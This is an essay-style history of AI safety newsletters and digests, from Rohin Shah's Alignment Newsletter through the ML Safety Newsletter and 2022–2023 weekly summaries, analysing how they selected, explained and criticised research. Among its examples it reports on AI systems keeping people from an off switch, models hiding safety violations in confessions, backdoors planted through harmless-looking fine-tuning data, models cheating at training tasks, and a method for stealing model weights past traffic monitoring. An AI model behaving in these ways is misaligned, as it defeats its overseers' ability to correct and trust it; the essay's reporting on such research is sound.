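# AI safety newsletters and weekly digests after the Alignment Newsletter

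## The Alignment Newsletter, 2018 to 2022

An AI safety digest is a recurring publication that selects and reports other people's recent work, or recent news, on the risks of AI. Some go out by email, some appear on a forum, and many do both. Rohin Shah, at first a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and later a researcher at DeepMind, published the Alignment Newsletter from April 2018 to July 2022. It was devoted mainly to research, and paired summaries of new work with a researcher's opinion of it. Whether later digests retreated from criticism into news, policy and company announcements depends partly on how far the newsletter was itself a work of criticism, and on what Shah chose to leave out of it.

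Alignment research studies how to build AI systems that reliably do what people want, including systems far more capable than their users. In 2018 the field was small and its literature was scattered. Some of the work came out as ordinary machine learning papers. Much of the rest came out as posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI risk, and on the Alignment Forum, a narrower site for alignment researchers that launched that year and shares its posts with LessWrong. Forum posts were not published in journals and were hard to find with academic search engines, so researchers had to follow both the conferences and the forums to keep up. Shah searched blogs, other newsletters, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site that filters new preprints. By 2019 he was complaining that Twitter had got worse and that Arxiv Sanity had more or less stopped working for him.

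### From an internal list to a public spreadsheet

The newsletter began at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley. Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) describes how someone at a CHAI seminar proposed that members take turns collecting new papers for one another. Shah was already collecting papers for his own notes, so he volunteered to do it for everyone. To save his colleagues more time, he added a short summary of each item and a note on who should read it. By the fourth internal email, he had found that he could not summarise everything, and he began sending some links without summaries.

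Shah opened the list to the public after a little under two months of this. The first public issue, on 9 April 2018, went to two addresses, including his own. His announcement brought in 139 more subscribers before the second issue.

Shah produced the newsletter from a spreadsheet. Each item had a row, with columns for its summary, the summariser's name and other details. He wrote a script that turned the new rows into an issue and threw an error if it found a mistake, such as an opinion without a summary. He later added a tag that inserted links to earlier entries. He told readers to think of him as the keeper of a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers who "incidentally also sends out a changelog" every week. Readers could look up a paper's summary before deciding whether to read the paper, or go through a whole category when writing a literature review. Shah admitted that the spreadsheet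 had gaps. It held nothing from before 2018, and it was thin on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents, because he often found that work hard to understand.

Shah also crossposted the issues to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers could comment. Robert Miles recorded an audio version, and Xiaohu Zhu translated the text into Mandarin.

### One entry, taken apart

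Issue #94 of the Alignment Newsletter, from 2020, has the usual layout. It opens with a highlights section for readers short on time, which in this issue contains only "Alignment as Translation", a forum post by John Wentworth. The next entries are grouped under headings such as "Learning human intent", "Handling groups of agents" and "Forecasting", and a later section covers progress in AI outside alignment. Each summary names the person who wrote it.

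Shah's summary begins, as the post does, with AI systems that come closer and closer to knowing everything. Wentworth argues that what people could do with technology would then be limited by the interface, the means by which they specify what the system should do. People think in everyday concepts, but the system might run detailed low-level simulations in which nothing matches those concepts neatly. Wentworth therefore takes the central problem of alignment to be translating between the two sets of abstractions while preserving meaning. According to the summary, Wentworth goes through several ways of doing this, but each only reduces the amount of translation still to do, and none supplies the first translation.

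Shah keeps his own view for a separate paragraph, labelled "Rohin's opinion". He likes this way of looking at alignment but hesitates to call translation the central problem. If bad translations were the main source of risk, he writes, he would first try something like an undo button or an off switch, so that people could notice that the machine had misunderstood them, reverse what it had done and try again. He thinks such an easy remedy won't work because the AI system is optimising for something. A system pursuing a goal may have reason to keep people away from the switch. Shah therefore disputes how central Wentworth's problem is, but not that it exists. He ends with a link to a longer discussion.

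A digest can do five jobs for its readers, and this short entry does some of each. Selection is deciding which items readers should know about, and Shah did it by making this post the highlight of the week. Explanation is describing how an author reached a result so that readers do not need the original, which takes two paragraphs here. Appraisal is a judgement of how strong or important the work is, made by someone who did not do it. Connection is saying how an item supports, contradicts or extends earlier work, as Shah does when he compares the translation problem with the older worry about systems that optimise. Record is keeping past entries where people can find and use them, in this case in the spreadsheet. Appraisal and connection together make up critical synthesis, which a list of links cannot supply.

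Linking to earlier issues had become routine by #94, whose remaining entries refer to eight of them, mostly to explain a term or to point to the work that a new paper builds on. Seven entries carry both a summary and an opinion, and the opinions range from a single sentence to a short argument. A contributor who signed as Zach found the results of a method for teaching a machine by demonstration promising, but noted that the researchers had run no ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. Shah worked in the field and often had a stake in the questions he gave opinions on, which he openly acknowledged. About a post by Jesse Clifton on AI systems that act for rival principals, he wrote that he preferred the framing in a paper he had co-authored. He was also one of the people interviewed for a piece that he summarised and approved of further down.

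### Readers and hours

Shah published figures twice, after one year and after three.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who opened an issue | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Share who clicked a link | 10–15% | about 4% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Clickers per issue (from the rows above) | about 90–130 | about 100 |

The number of people opening an issue had doubled, while the number going on to an original paper had hardly changed. Shah gave several possible explanations: old subscribers lose interest without unsubscribing, issues by 2021 had fewer items to catch a reader's attention, and the summaries now explained more, so readers had less reason to click. The last would be a sign of success, but the figures alone are not enough to distinguish it from the other two. Subscriptions kept growing, and the EA Forum's *Alignment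 Newsletter* page gives more than 2,600 subscribers as of May 2022.

Shah was puzzled about who the subscribers were. In 2019 he estimated that researchers in AI safety, strategy and policy would account for only 100 to 200 of the 889, even if most of them had signed up. He drew 25 names at random and looked them up. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk, two were AI researchers sympathetic to it, and six were researchers with no public sign of interest in the subject. He could not easily trace another five. He was surprised that so many people outside technical safety research stayed subscribed, because he wrote for researchers in that field and assumed readers knew its jargon.

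Comments on the retrospective partly resolve the puzzle. Several readers described themselves as laypeople who skimmed to keep a rough picture of the field, and one of them also asked for a yearly overview. A second-year college student was learning the subject by looking up whatever the summaries left unexplained. One reader closer to the research had no other dependable way to keep up, and wrote that if the newsletter went away, "I don't know how I would find all the new relevant papers".

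In 2019, each issue took Shah about 15 hours, or 15 to 20 hours in total including the work of Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, who had begun contributing summaries in autumn 2018. Shah would have done some of the reading anyway. In the early months, he estimated that the newsletter added four or five hours to his week. A year later, when he felt less need to read so many papers, it added eight to ten. Over the first year he spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter, including 300 to 400 that he would otherwise have spent on something else. By his estimate, that was as much time as he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including writing and talks.

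Shah spent very little of this time choosing what to cover. In the EA Forum comments on the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, a reader suggested that a growing literature would take longer to sift. Shah replied that he could decide in about five minutes whether an item belonged in the newsletter. "It's actually reading and summarizing it that takes time", he wrote. Anyone who wanted to run a digest in fewer hours would therefore save the most time by cutting back on the summaries.

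Shah could not say whether the hours were well spent. He hoped above all that the newsletter led researchers to follow areas outside their own, but he had almost no evidence on whether it did. Apart from one colleague at CHAI, someone commented on the content perhaps once every three or four weeks. Comments on LessWrong were similarly sparse over the whole run. His index of the issues there, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), shows no comments for 82 of the 173, including #94. Shah took some comfort from the thanks he got from people in the field, and he judged the newsletter probably worthwhile. He also saw a real chance that he would reverse that judgement if he better understood what readers got from it, and he was no more certain two years later.

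### From advertisements to explanations

By the summer of 2019, Shah was falling behind. Issues came out every other week, and in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, Shah (2019) counted more than 100 articles that he would probably have wanted to send out but had not got to. He asked for people who would write at least 20 summaries each, and had applicants submit a sample. He also hoped that more writers would bring in a wider range of opinion. As his own views on alignment had firmed up, he wrote, he had become worse at reading other people's posts from their authors' point of view.

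The recruiting worked for a time. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), the newsletter had eight active summarisers that September, all of whom could choose to be paid, and Georg Arndt had taken over the publishing. Weekly issues resumed. But by April 2021 more than half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries and the rest wrote them only occasionally, so Shah was again doing most of the work. He did not consider this a failure. He said he could have recruited again but had chosen not to because the newsletter was turning into something else.

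Shah described how the newsletter was changing by distinguishing two kinds of summary. An advertisement states the problem and the result, but not how the researchers got from one to the other, and helps readers decide whether to open the paper. An explanation conveys the key insight that made the result possible, with jargon defined and examples worked, so that readers can learn it without opening the paper. The first public issues had aimed only to write advertisements. Over three years Shah moved towards explanations, and for a few subjects he devoted a whole issue to a single explanation.

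For example, issue #173, from July 2022, covers a paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind on how best to divide a fixed amount of training computation between making a language model bigger and training it on more text. Shah's first paragraph is enough to interest readers in the paper. He reports that existing models had been trained on too little text for their size, and that a new model called Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher on a wide variety of measures, using the same training computation with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. He then tells readers that they can safely skip to the opinion, and sets out the derivation for those who keep reading.

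Suppose that the best number of parameters *N* and the best amount of training data *D* grow as powers of the available computation *C*, so that *N* ∝ *C*^*a* and *D* ∝ *C*^*b*. The computation used in training is proportional to *N* times *D*, so *a* + *b* must equal 1. In the method Shah liked best of the three in the paper, the researchers fix *C*, train models of different sizes with that much computation, fit a parabola to the losses and read off the size at its minimum. They repeat this for other values of *C* and fit a curve through the minima, which gives *a* ≈ 0.49, or roughly a half. With ten times the computation, the model and the dataset should therefore each be about 3.2 times larger. The earlier paper on such scaling laws had put *a* at 0.74, which would have meant a model 5.5 times larger with only 1.8 times the data.

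In his opinion on the paper, Shah says its effect on forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive should depend on the forecasting method. Someone who extrapolates from recent progress should expect it sooner, since the same money now buys a more capable model. The "biological anchors" method, which Shah had explained at length in #121, starts from an estimate of how large a model would have to be. A model of a given size turns out to need more computation than people had thought, which by itself makes the forecast date later. Shah was unsure whether the other numbers in the method should also change. A reader could not get this explanation, or the connection to forecasting, from the paper's abstract.

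As entries grew longer, each issue had fewer of them. The alignment literature kept growing over those two years, so each issue covered a shrinking share of it. Shah's choices also became more personal. By 2021 he was picking articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment, and he wrote that other researchers would likely choose quite a different set. He warned that the newsletter no longer gave as good an overview of the field as it once had, though he thought it still served fairly well.

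### The policy against strong criticism

Shah called the opinions "probably the key feature of the newsletter", and his argument for them is a good one. Many papers and posts are written to impress. Even honest authors write up ideas because they think them important, so a reader who relies on authors gets an overly enthusiastic picture. A researcher who did not do the work can correct for this. For the same reason, Shah worried about the items he had written himself, which no one else reviewed in this way.

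From the beginning, Shah kept strong criticism of particular research out of the public issues. The *One Year Retrospective* gives three reasons. First, his criticisms were often too strong or based on a misunderstanding. When he had a negative impression of a paper or research agenda, he thought there was about a 90% chance that his opinion of it would improve after he talked to the authors, who know more about why an approach might work than they manage to write down. He expected the same to be true of any summariser. Second, he feared information cascades, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it, and their agreement then persuades more people, though nobody has checked the belief. Nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so a dismissive line from Shah could become a consensus based only on his reading. Third, he did not want to alienate people.

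The 90% was his guess about himself, not a count of cases, and it combines two reasons an opinion may improve. The author may supply a missing argument, in which case the first impression was wrong. Or the first impression may not have been wrong, but it is hard to keep thinking poorly of a project after a friendly hour with the person behind it.

Shah was less worried about cascades than the policy might suggest. Each issue covered so much that he doubted any single idea could spread through it, though a large theme repeated often might. His test case was his own general opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had expressed this opposition often, but it had plainly not taken over the field. A commenter added that the label "opinion" also offered protection, since it showed readers that the summariser and author might disagree. Shah agreed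 that this helped but was not sure it was enough. He pointed out that people believe journalists uncritically too, and said he was concerned about researchers reading about areas other than their own. The same commenter suggested that, instead of staying silent, two or more contributors could write separate opinions on one paper. On the EA Forum, another reader described the newsletter as a clearinghouse for alignment research with strong amplifying effects, and Shah agreed as far as safety researchers were concerned.

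The script that built the email could produce two versions from the same spreadsheet, one for CHAI and one for everyone else. Strong critiques appeared only in the CHAI version. Shah also pressed his disagreements on the Alignment Forum, by email and in person.

Shah acknowledged that by not saying everything he believed, he was more likely to give a false impression by accident. He also acknowledged that disagreement is one of the main ways a field finds its confusions and makes progress, and that it is probably more fun to read. He answered that the progress did not have to happen in the newsletter. That is a fair answer for people who had the other channels, but a subscriber outside Berkeley had mainly the public edition, and could not tell whether a mild opinion meant that Shah had no serious objection or that he had put it in the CHAI version. The policy may also have led to fewer corrections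 from readers. One commenter, who thought it sensible for a newsletter, said that the lack of strong negative opinions made readers less likely to feel an urgent need to correct something.

The newsletter did carry milder disagreement, as the entry on Wentworth shows. In *AN #80* Shah summarised an interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had taken some hope from the fact that people usually solve "clean" algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible. Shah accepted that record but argued that AI risk is a messy problem and may take longer, because nobody can state it formally without relying on intuitive notions such as "optimization" or "trying to do something". The issue drew 95 comments on LessWrong, and no other issue drew more than 20. Its theme was whether AI risk might be solved without extra effort from people who worry about the far future, which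 would have attracted argument even without Shah's objection.

The public newsletter was good at explaining research, connecting it to other work and keeping a record of it. Its appraisal was deliberately gentle, so it sets a less critical standard for later digests than the word "opinion" suggests. Readers could learn from it that an argument had a gap or an experiment lacked a control, but not that a line of research was a waste of time, even if Shah thought so. In 2021 he asked readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work at all. He chose items for what other researchers would find useful to know, which could leave out solid incremental progress, and he said he often misjudged a piece's importance, even by his own standards.

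### A hiatus, two more issues and no farewell

The audio version of issue #171 is dated 23 January 2022 (Alignment Newsletter Podcast, *Alignment Newsletter #171*, 2022). The issue's highlight was a long dialogue between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is. Shah had sent both men his draft summaries and asked them to check that he was not misrepresenting them, since a conversation is harder to summarise accurately than a paper. The next issue came out more than five months later.

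Issue #172 of the Alignment Newsletter, in early July, opens with an apology from Shah, who had been very busy and "realistically" also "a bit tired of writing it". He meant to start again but would not promise a weekly schedule. The issue has no entries about papers, technical posts or experiments. Instead, it lists a reader survey, a $250,000 prize for finding tasks at which language models get worse as they grow, a $500 bounty for ways of presenting the alignment problem to students, and many job advertisements. Shah described these as things he should have advertised earlier whose deadlines had not yet passed.

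They came back later that month in #173, which had the Chinchilla entry and several others in the old style. No further issue followed. Shah's LessWrong index ends at #173, and the newest episode of the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* is the reading of that issue, dated 21 July 2022. In 2019 he had said that if he ever decided to stop, he would continue for three more months, for the sake of stability, while he worked out what should happen to the newsletter. Neither the index nor the podcast has a notice that he was stopping, and when Shah last told subscribers about the newsletter's future, he said he intended to keep writing it. In 2026 the index still described it as a weekly publication.

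## The ML Safety Newsletter, from 2021

Dan Hendrycks had been writing summaries for the Alignment Newsletter for three years when he started his own digest, the ML Safety Newsletter, in the autumn of 2021. Shah's newsletter was still coming out, and Hendrycks still wrote for it, but he also wanted to reach other people. He introduced the new digest as part of "a larger community building effort" and said it would cover empirical safety research each month in a form "palatable to the broader machine learning research community".

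His reasons for wanting something palatable appeared in Shah's newsletter that autumn. Alignment Newsletter #167 highlighted *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), in which Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues list research problems for people in machine learning (ML). Hendrycks wrote both the summary and the opinion, so the newsletter gave no independent assessment of the paper, but the opinion explains his strategy frankly. He thought safety needed thousands of researchers, and he wanted more than a third of the ML community working on it. Effective altruism, a movement that included many people worried about AI risk, was far too small to supply them. He hoped to attract other ML researchers with interesting problems and by making safety work prestigious, and did not expect "alignment philosophy arguments" to win them over.

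Hendrycks thought most academics would stay away from research that made sense only for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. He and his co-authors therefore avoided the term, and either hinted at existential risk or wrote "permanent catastrophe". He later co-wrote a forum post with the same explanation, that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

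Shah's subscribers did get some of that discussion, because Hendrycks added a note on how each problem bears on existential risk. Adversarial robustness, for instance, is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. It matters beyond image classifiers because developers may train one system to score another's performance. The system being scored then has an incentive to find inputs that the scorer gets wrong, much as an attacker would. In the first issue of his own newsletter, Hendrycks listed robustness papers but deliberately left out this connection to existential risk, which mattered most to readers of the older digest.

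### Four headings and what fell outside them

Hendrycks and colleagues divide safety research into four areas. Robustness research aims to make systems withstand attacks and rare events. Monitoring research helps people notice when something is wrong, for example by detecting anomalies, making a model's stated confidence accurate and its answers honest, or finding capabilities and planted triggers that its makers do not know about. Alignment research tries to give systems objectives that capture what people value and to stop them from exploiting flaws in those objectives. External safety research uses machine learning to protect the setting in which people run these systems, through better computer security and better institutional decisions.

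The first issue has a section for each. Under robustness, Hendrycks featured a method that helps image models handle unfamiliar pictures. It raised one model's accuracy on cartoons, origami, toys and similar images from 33.0% to 44.8%, though he wrote that it was unclear why it worked so well. Under alignment, he featured a study of proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on a stand-in measure while doing worse at the real task. The external safety section has no featured paper, but it links to an analysis of security flaws in code written by GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and to an ML system for improved decision making. These match the two problems the paper lists under that heading.

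Hendrycks and colleagues later renamed the fourth area "systemic safety". *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the announcement of an event at one of the main ML conferences, uses that name and takes its research areas from the same paper.

Hendrycks used the list to sort papers by topic, but it did not determine how much space each area got. In an appendix, he and his colleagues rate the problems by importance, neglect and tractability. They class adversarial robustness as one of the most heavily researched topics at leading conferences, and ML for cybersecurity as both neglected and full of easy gains. Yet the first issue opened with five papers on robustness and included a single link on cybersecurity. A digest of recent papers will tend to give more space to areas that produce more papers. This made some sense for Hendrycks's intended audience, since the appendix also suggests that newcomers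 may do more good on popular problems that are ready to work on.

Conceptual work from the forums had no obvious place in this scheme. A few weeks earlier, Shah had summarised two posts by the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris in Alignment Newsletter #165. In one, Shlegeris suggests that some researchers disagree about methods because they are picturing AI systems of different ability, and so are solving different problems. In the other, he separates how much the best theoretical proposals would help from how closely anyone could put them into practice. Neither argument is based on an experiment, and the ML Safety Newsletter's first issue has nothing like them. *MLSN #3* covered a forum debate about what the word "alignment" should mean in one line of links.

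Hendrycks did use ideas from the forums, including inner optimisation, the worry that a system may come to pursue its own goal instead of the one its developers wrote down. The paper introduces this worry with a maxim from systems theory, "intrasystem goals come first", because he expected that to persuade more people. An idea from the forums could therefore reach ML researchers once somebody had put it in terms they would recognise, preferably with an experiment attached. The arguments over whether such ideas were sound mostly stayed on the forums. Shah had connected those arguments to the experimental papers week after week, but someone who read only the new digest would hardly have known about them.

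### TruthfulQA in both digests

Both newsletters covered TruthfulQA, a benchmark by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Shah made it the highlight of Alignment Newsletter #165, in September 2021. Hendrycks put it under monitoring in his first issue, because honest answers make a model easier to supervise.

Shah wrote six paragraphs, beginning with an example. Someone asks a model what rules all artificial intelligences follow. The question is rare in writing about the real world but natural in discussions of Isaac Asimov's novels, so a system trained to predict the next word will probably answer with Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, as GPT-3 did. Such an answer is an "imitative falsehood", a false answer that training encourages. Larger models are better at imitating their training text, so they should produce more of these falsehoods.

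He then explained how Lin and colleagues tested this. They wrote questions that they expected some people to get wrong and kept 437 after filtering for ones that GPT-3 missed, then wrote another 380 without the filter. Human judges marked the answers, and "no comment" counted as truthful. Larger models did worse on these questions, though they did better on ordinary trivia questions built in a similar way. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for people. Because human marking is slow, Lin and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 to predict the judges' verdicts, and it worked reasonably well on models it had not seen.

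Hendrycks summarized the paper by Lin and colleagues in five sentences. He reported that GPT-3 imitates human misconceptions and that larger models repeat them more often. He also included a result that Shah had left out, that a model with 6 billion parameters did 17% worse than one with 0.125 billion. He did not explain how the questions were chosen or mention the trivia comparison and the human score. In the terms Shah used for his own summaries, this is an advertisement, and it is a good one because an ML researcher could use it to decide whether to open the paper.

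They also judged the result differently. Hendrycks wrote that it "demonstrates" that simple training objectives can produce misaligned models, and that researchers would have to find ways to counteract a new failure mode. Shah liked the example too, but suspected that better prompts might easily fix the problem. If the prompt made clear the question was about the real world, a more capable model might work out that Asimov was irrelevant. Lin and colleagues had tried the helpful prompt only on the largest model, so their results could not show whether larger models still did worse with a good prompt. Shah wanted to see the smaller models tested with the same prompt.

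Neither Shah nor Hendrycks did much to connect the paper to earlier work. Shah described it as one example of the alignment failures that persist as models improve, and linked to a commentary on the Alignment Forum. Hendrycks linked to a longer report on building truthful and honest models.

Later results fit Shah's doubt better than the warning. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a paper on lying by language models that Hendrycks co-wrote, points out that truthfulness benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, so a more capable model can look more honest just because it knows more. By then, greater capability was raising scores on tests of this kind. This does not show that prompts were the reason, but Shah had told readers of #165 that the trend might not last.

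### Fewer papers, longer entries

The first issue covered 15 papers, 12 of them in one line each. Hendrycks's short entries sometimes included a judgement. In *MLSN #3* he called one comparison of image models "more fair and careful" than earlier ones, and in *MLSN #4* he recommended the last lecture of a series on the ethics of advanced AI. *MLSN #4* also announced a subreddit where new safety papers were posted several times a week, including ones the newsletter did not cover.

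The introduction shows the project changing hands. By *MLSN #8*, "I am writing" had become "CAIS is writing", referring to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs. The explanations had also grown longer. The first entry in #8 covers mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out how the individual parts of a network produce its behaviour, and begins by explaining what the field is and what its researchers hope to achieve. In *MLSN #9*, the stated aim changed from being "palatable" to the ML community to being "accessible" to it. The Center now recommends the newsletter to subscribers of its non-technical AI Safety Newsletter for "highly technical safety news".

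The current format dates from about September 2025. Issues #14 and #15 began by describing a paper, but #16 began with a one-line summary marked "TLDR". Its first entry is *Prophet Arena*, which describes a test of how well models forecast events. An entry now consists of a TLDR, several paragraphs of explanation with figures from the paper, and a closing part called "Why This Matters". The newsletter no longer has the lists of links or the four headings. Issue #18, which begins with *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*, covers three papers, and #19, which begins with *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, covers four. Shah's newsletter had also moved towards fewer items and fuller accounts of each.

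Alice Blair, who writes the recent issues, explains methods well enough that many readers could skip the paper. Her entry on confessions in #19 is typical. Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-5 on ordinary tasks, and a quarter of the time they also had it report afterwards whether it had broken the company's safety policy. A second model judged the report, and GPT-5 earned a reward for accuracy whether or not it had misbehaved. Blair warns that if developers used the confessions to train away bad behaviour, they would favour models that behave well and say so, but also models that behave badly and hide it. The researchers therefore kept the confession training separate from the training on behaviour.

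### How far "Why This Matters" goes

The fullest entry in #18 is "Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors", on research by Truthful AI. The group found that fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, can teach it a much broader lesson than its developers intended. Training on a few old-fashioned words, for example, can lead it to talk about everything as if it lived in the past. Examples that look harmless one by one can still produce harmful behaviour, which in some cases stays hidden until a particular cue appears.

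Blair gives the researchers' explanation that a model settles on whichever rule is simplest or most natural. "I live in the past" is a simpler rule than "I live in the present but use old words for a few things". She then connects the finding to two earlier ones. Truthful AI had already shown that models trained to write insecure code became harmful in conversations unrelated to code, and researchers at Anthropic had found something similar in models that learned to cheat at their training tasks. The entry compares well with Shah's in how it explains the finding and connects it to earlier work.

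In the part headed "Why This Matters", Blair concludes that if harmless-looking examples can corrupt a model, companies that let customers fine-tune their models cannot rely on filters that look for harmful content. She adds that nobody knows how often this happens with ordinary training data that no one has tampered with, so readers can't assume that every fine-tuned model is affected. Both points are useful, but she accepts the experiments as they stand. She does not discuss how large or consistent the effects were, or whether anything besides a preference for simple rules could explain them. Shah had asked that kind of question about TruthfulQA.

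In the confessions entry, Blair also gives a reason for her verdict. She finds the method promising because, in every observed case where GPT-5 failed to report a violation, the cause was confusion rather than an attempt to hide it. Her reasoning depends on how the researchers distinguished confusion from concealment, which she does not discuss.

The newsletter's framing is sometimes stronger than the evidence supports. Issue #19 covers a study that examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for signs that users were giving up their own judgement to it. In the one-line summary, Blair writes that a growing number of users "are becoming disempowered", which the study did not find. Further down, she says that actual rates are hard to measure from chat records alone, and that the increase over time was in the potential for disempowerment, in conversations on which users had left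 feedback.

Readers have rarely supplied the criticism the newsletter lacks. By mid-2026, the LessWrong posts of #17 and #19 had no comments and #18 had three, according to Blair's list of her posts. Her short post about an odd behavior of Google's Gemini 3 had 42 comments. LessWrong was never the newsletter's main audience, and ML researchers may discuss the issues elsewhere, but no published reply provides the kind of commentary that "Rohin's opinion" did in the Alignment Newsletter.

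### Papers from the Center and its director

At least three issues cover work by Hendrycks or the Center. Issue #9 includes a paper on why natural selection may favour AI systems over people. *Robustness and Evolution*, an issue of another digest, attributes that paper to Hendrycks. Issue #10 includes an overview of catastrophic AI risks, and Hendrycks posted a series on the same subject to the EA Forum as Dan H. The contents lists at the top of both issues give topics but not authors.

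The third case, in #19, is a study of how a thief might steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights make a very large file, so a data centre that watches its outgoing traffic would notice someone copying it. The study shows that a thief could compress the weights so much that the model works badly, smuggle out the smaller file, and then repair the model with extra training. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the repair took 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, compared with the 7 trillion needed to train it from scratch.

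Blair says in her first sentence that the researchers come from the Center for AI Safety, Georgia Tech and Penn. She does not say that the Center publishes the newsletter, though readers can infer it from the end of the issue, which advertises the Center's fellowship and lists its other projects. She states firmly that the study shows previous analyses "significantly underestimate" how easily people could steal model weights, provided the thieves have the computing power for the repair. She does not mention that a model of 1.5 billion parameters is tiny compared with any that a thief would want. In #18 she had made a similar point about another group's method for reading a model's hidden goals, noting that its developers had tried it only on fairly small models. One omission does not prove favouritism, but it does show why Shah wanted opinions from people who had no part in the work.

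### Nineteen issues in four and a half years

The newsletter did not keep to its monthly schedule. The introduction to *MLSN #2* no longer used the word "monthly". Issue #19 came out in March 2026, by which time a monthly digest started in autumn 2021 would have published more than fifty issues.

| Issues | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| #1 to #10 | autumn 2021 to September 2023 | about two and a half months |
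| #10 to #14 | September 2023 to about mid-2025 | about five months |
| #14 to #19 | about mid-2025 to March 2026 | a little under two months |

The dates of #10 and the last three issues come from forum listings, including Dan H's. The date of #14 is an estimate based on Reletter's directory page for the *ML Safety Newsletter*, which in about May 2026 listed the issue as a year old and the newsletter's frequency as "Infrequently". The slow stretch began in the year the Center launched its AI Safety Newsletter. In #10, the Center told readers that the new publication was more frequent and covered developments beyond technical papers.

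The pace recovered in 2025. Reletter lists Hendrycks and Blair as the authors. Blair, who says on her LessWrong profile "I write the ML Safety Newsletter", posted #17 on 19 November 2025, #18 on 20 January 2026 and #19 on 12 March. As of June 2026 her page showed no later issue, and there seems to have been none since. The Center's AI Safety Newsletter was still coming out every two weeks in August and September 2026.

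## Weekly research summaries of 2022 and 2023

After Shah sent the last Alignment Newsletter in July 2022, the ML Safety Newsletter still came out, but only every two or three months. Other people tried to cover new work weekly or monthly, and three of them began within about two months of Shah's last issue. The five digests below differ mainly in how their writers chose items and whether they commented on them.

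| Digest | Dates | Issues | Selection | Typical entry | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Matters | March 2022 to March 2023 | 9 | Research and news on existential risk | One sentence, or a paragraph for featured work | Occasional |
| Zoe Williams's forum summaries | August 2022 to May 2023 | About 33 | Popular posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum | A few sentences | None as a rule |
| Quintin Pope's paper roundups | September 2022 to mid-2023 | 5 | Papers that safety researchers may have missed | The abstract and a comment | On nearly every paper |
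| Apart Research's ML Safety Updates | October 2022 to April 2023 | At most 29 | Papers, forum posts and training programmes | 70 to 170 words | Occasional, mostly praise |
| Daniel Paleka's AI safety takes | From about 2022 | Some of 35 posts | Research and news | A sentence or two | Brief |

Three of the counts depend on the newsletter directory Reletter. Its *Apart Research* page lists 31 posts, but one is a "Coming soon" notice and another reports the results of a contest. Its *EA & LW Forum Weekly Summaries* page lists 34 issues by Williams, the last of which is a notice that the summaries were stopping. Paleka's 35 posts include many essays.

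### Apart's case for a weekly series

Apart Research, which runs weekend research contests called hackathons, summarised new safety research in YouTube videos of four to six minutes for seven weeks before adding a podcast and a written version. Esben Kran announced the ML Safety Updates on 22 October 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Newsletters* page.

Kran argued that alignment research had grown a great deal, and that much useful work on cybersecurity, legislation, robustness and monitoring never appeared on the forums. The existing digests either favoured particular topics or had fallen behind. Those on alignment covered theory in depth, but none covered the week's events. Kran's list of alternatives included the ML Safety Newsletter, Pope's "wonderfully comprehensive" roundups, a newsletter of opportunities from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, Robert Miles's videos and the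 writer Scott Alexander's occasional posts on alignment.

The announcement also set out what could go wrong. Apart might misrepresent someone's research, which Kran called "a real risk" because the updates would come out every week. By summarising work within existing approaches, it might hold back new ideas. Presenting AI safety poorly might put off machine learning researchers and public bodies. And if Apart stopped publishing the series, its past existence might keep others from starting another.

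Apart linked to its manuscripts so that readers could comment on them, and promised not to skip an article just because forum users had given it few votes. It also promised that if it stopped, it would say so publicly and ask others to take over.

Some small mistakes got through. The announcement described the ML Safety Newsletter as monthly, which it no longer was. In January 2023 Apart placed the Center for AI Safety at the University of California, Berkeley, and presented it as an example of academic research, although it is a separate non-profit. Readers could easily check both claims, unlike a summary that misreads a proof.

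The last few issues were mostly about research. Apart Research's *Apart Newsletter #28*, from about the end of April 2023, has seven research items, three of which get a short section each. Courses, jobs and conferences follow. The issue has no news items, though earlier that month Apart had run a short list of "AI updates", including Anthropic's leaked plans to spend $5 billion over four years. Apart told readers that there were already far too many such developments to list in a week, and referred them to other channels, including Zvi Mowshowitz's.

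Apart's entries usually gave the result and enough of the method to understand it. One covers Yonadav Shavit's proposal for checking that AI developers obey limits on training. Chip makers would install firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, to log a network's weights during training. Inspectors would examine the logs for violations, and governments would monitor the supply chain to ensure the chips had the firmware. Apart called this "one of the first concrete, promising, and in-depth proposals" of its kind. Apart did not discuss how a developer might evade the scheme, which readers would need to know to judge how promising it is.

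Apart did sometimes connect one result to another. Issue #27 describes a network trained to make legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that the network did not represent the board state linearly, which counted against a common theory of how networks store information. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, then showed that a different interpretation of the same features made a linear reading possible. Apart covered both findings in two short paragraphs, correcting the wrong lesson that readers would have taken from the first paper alone.

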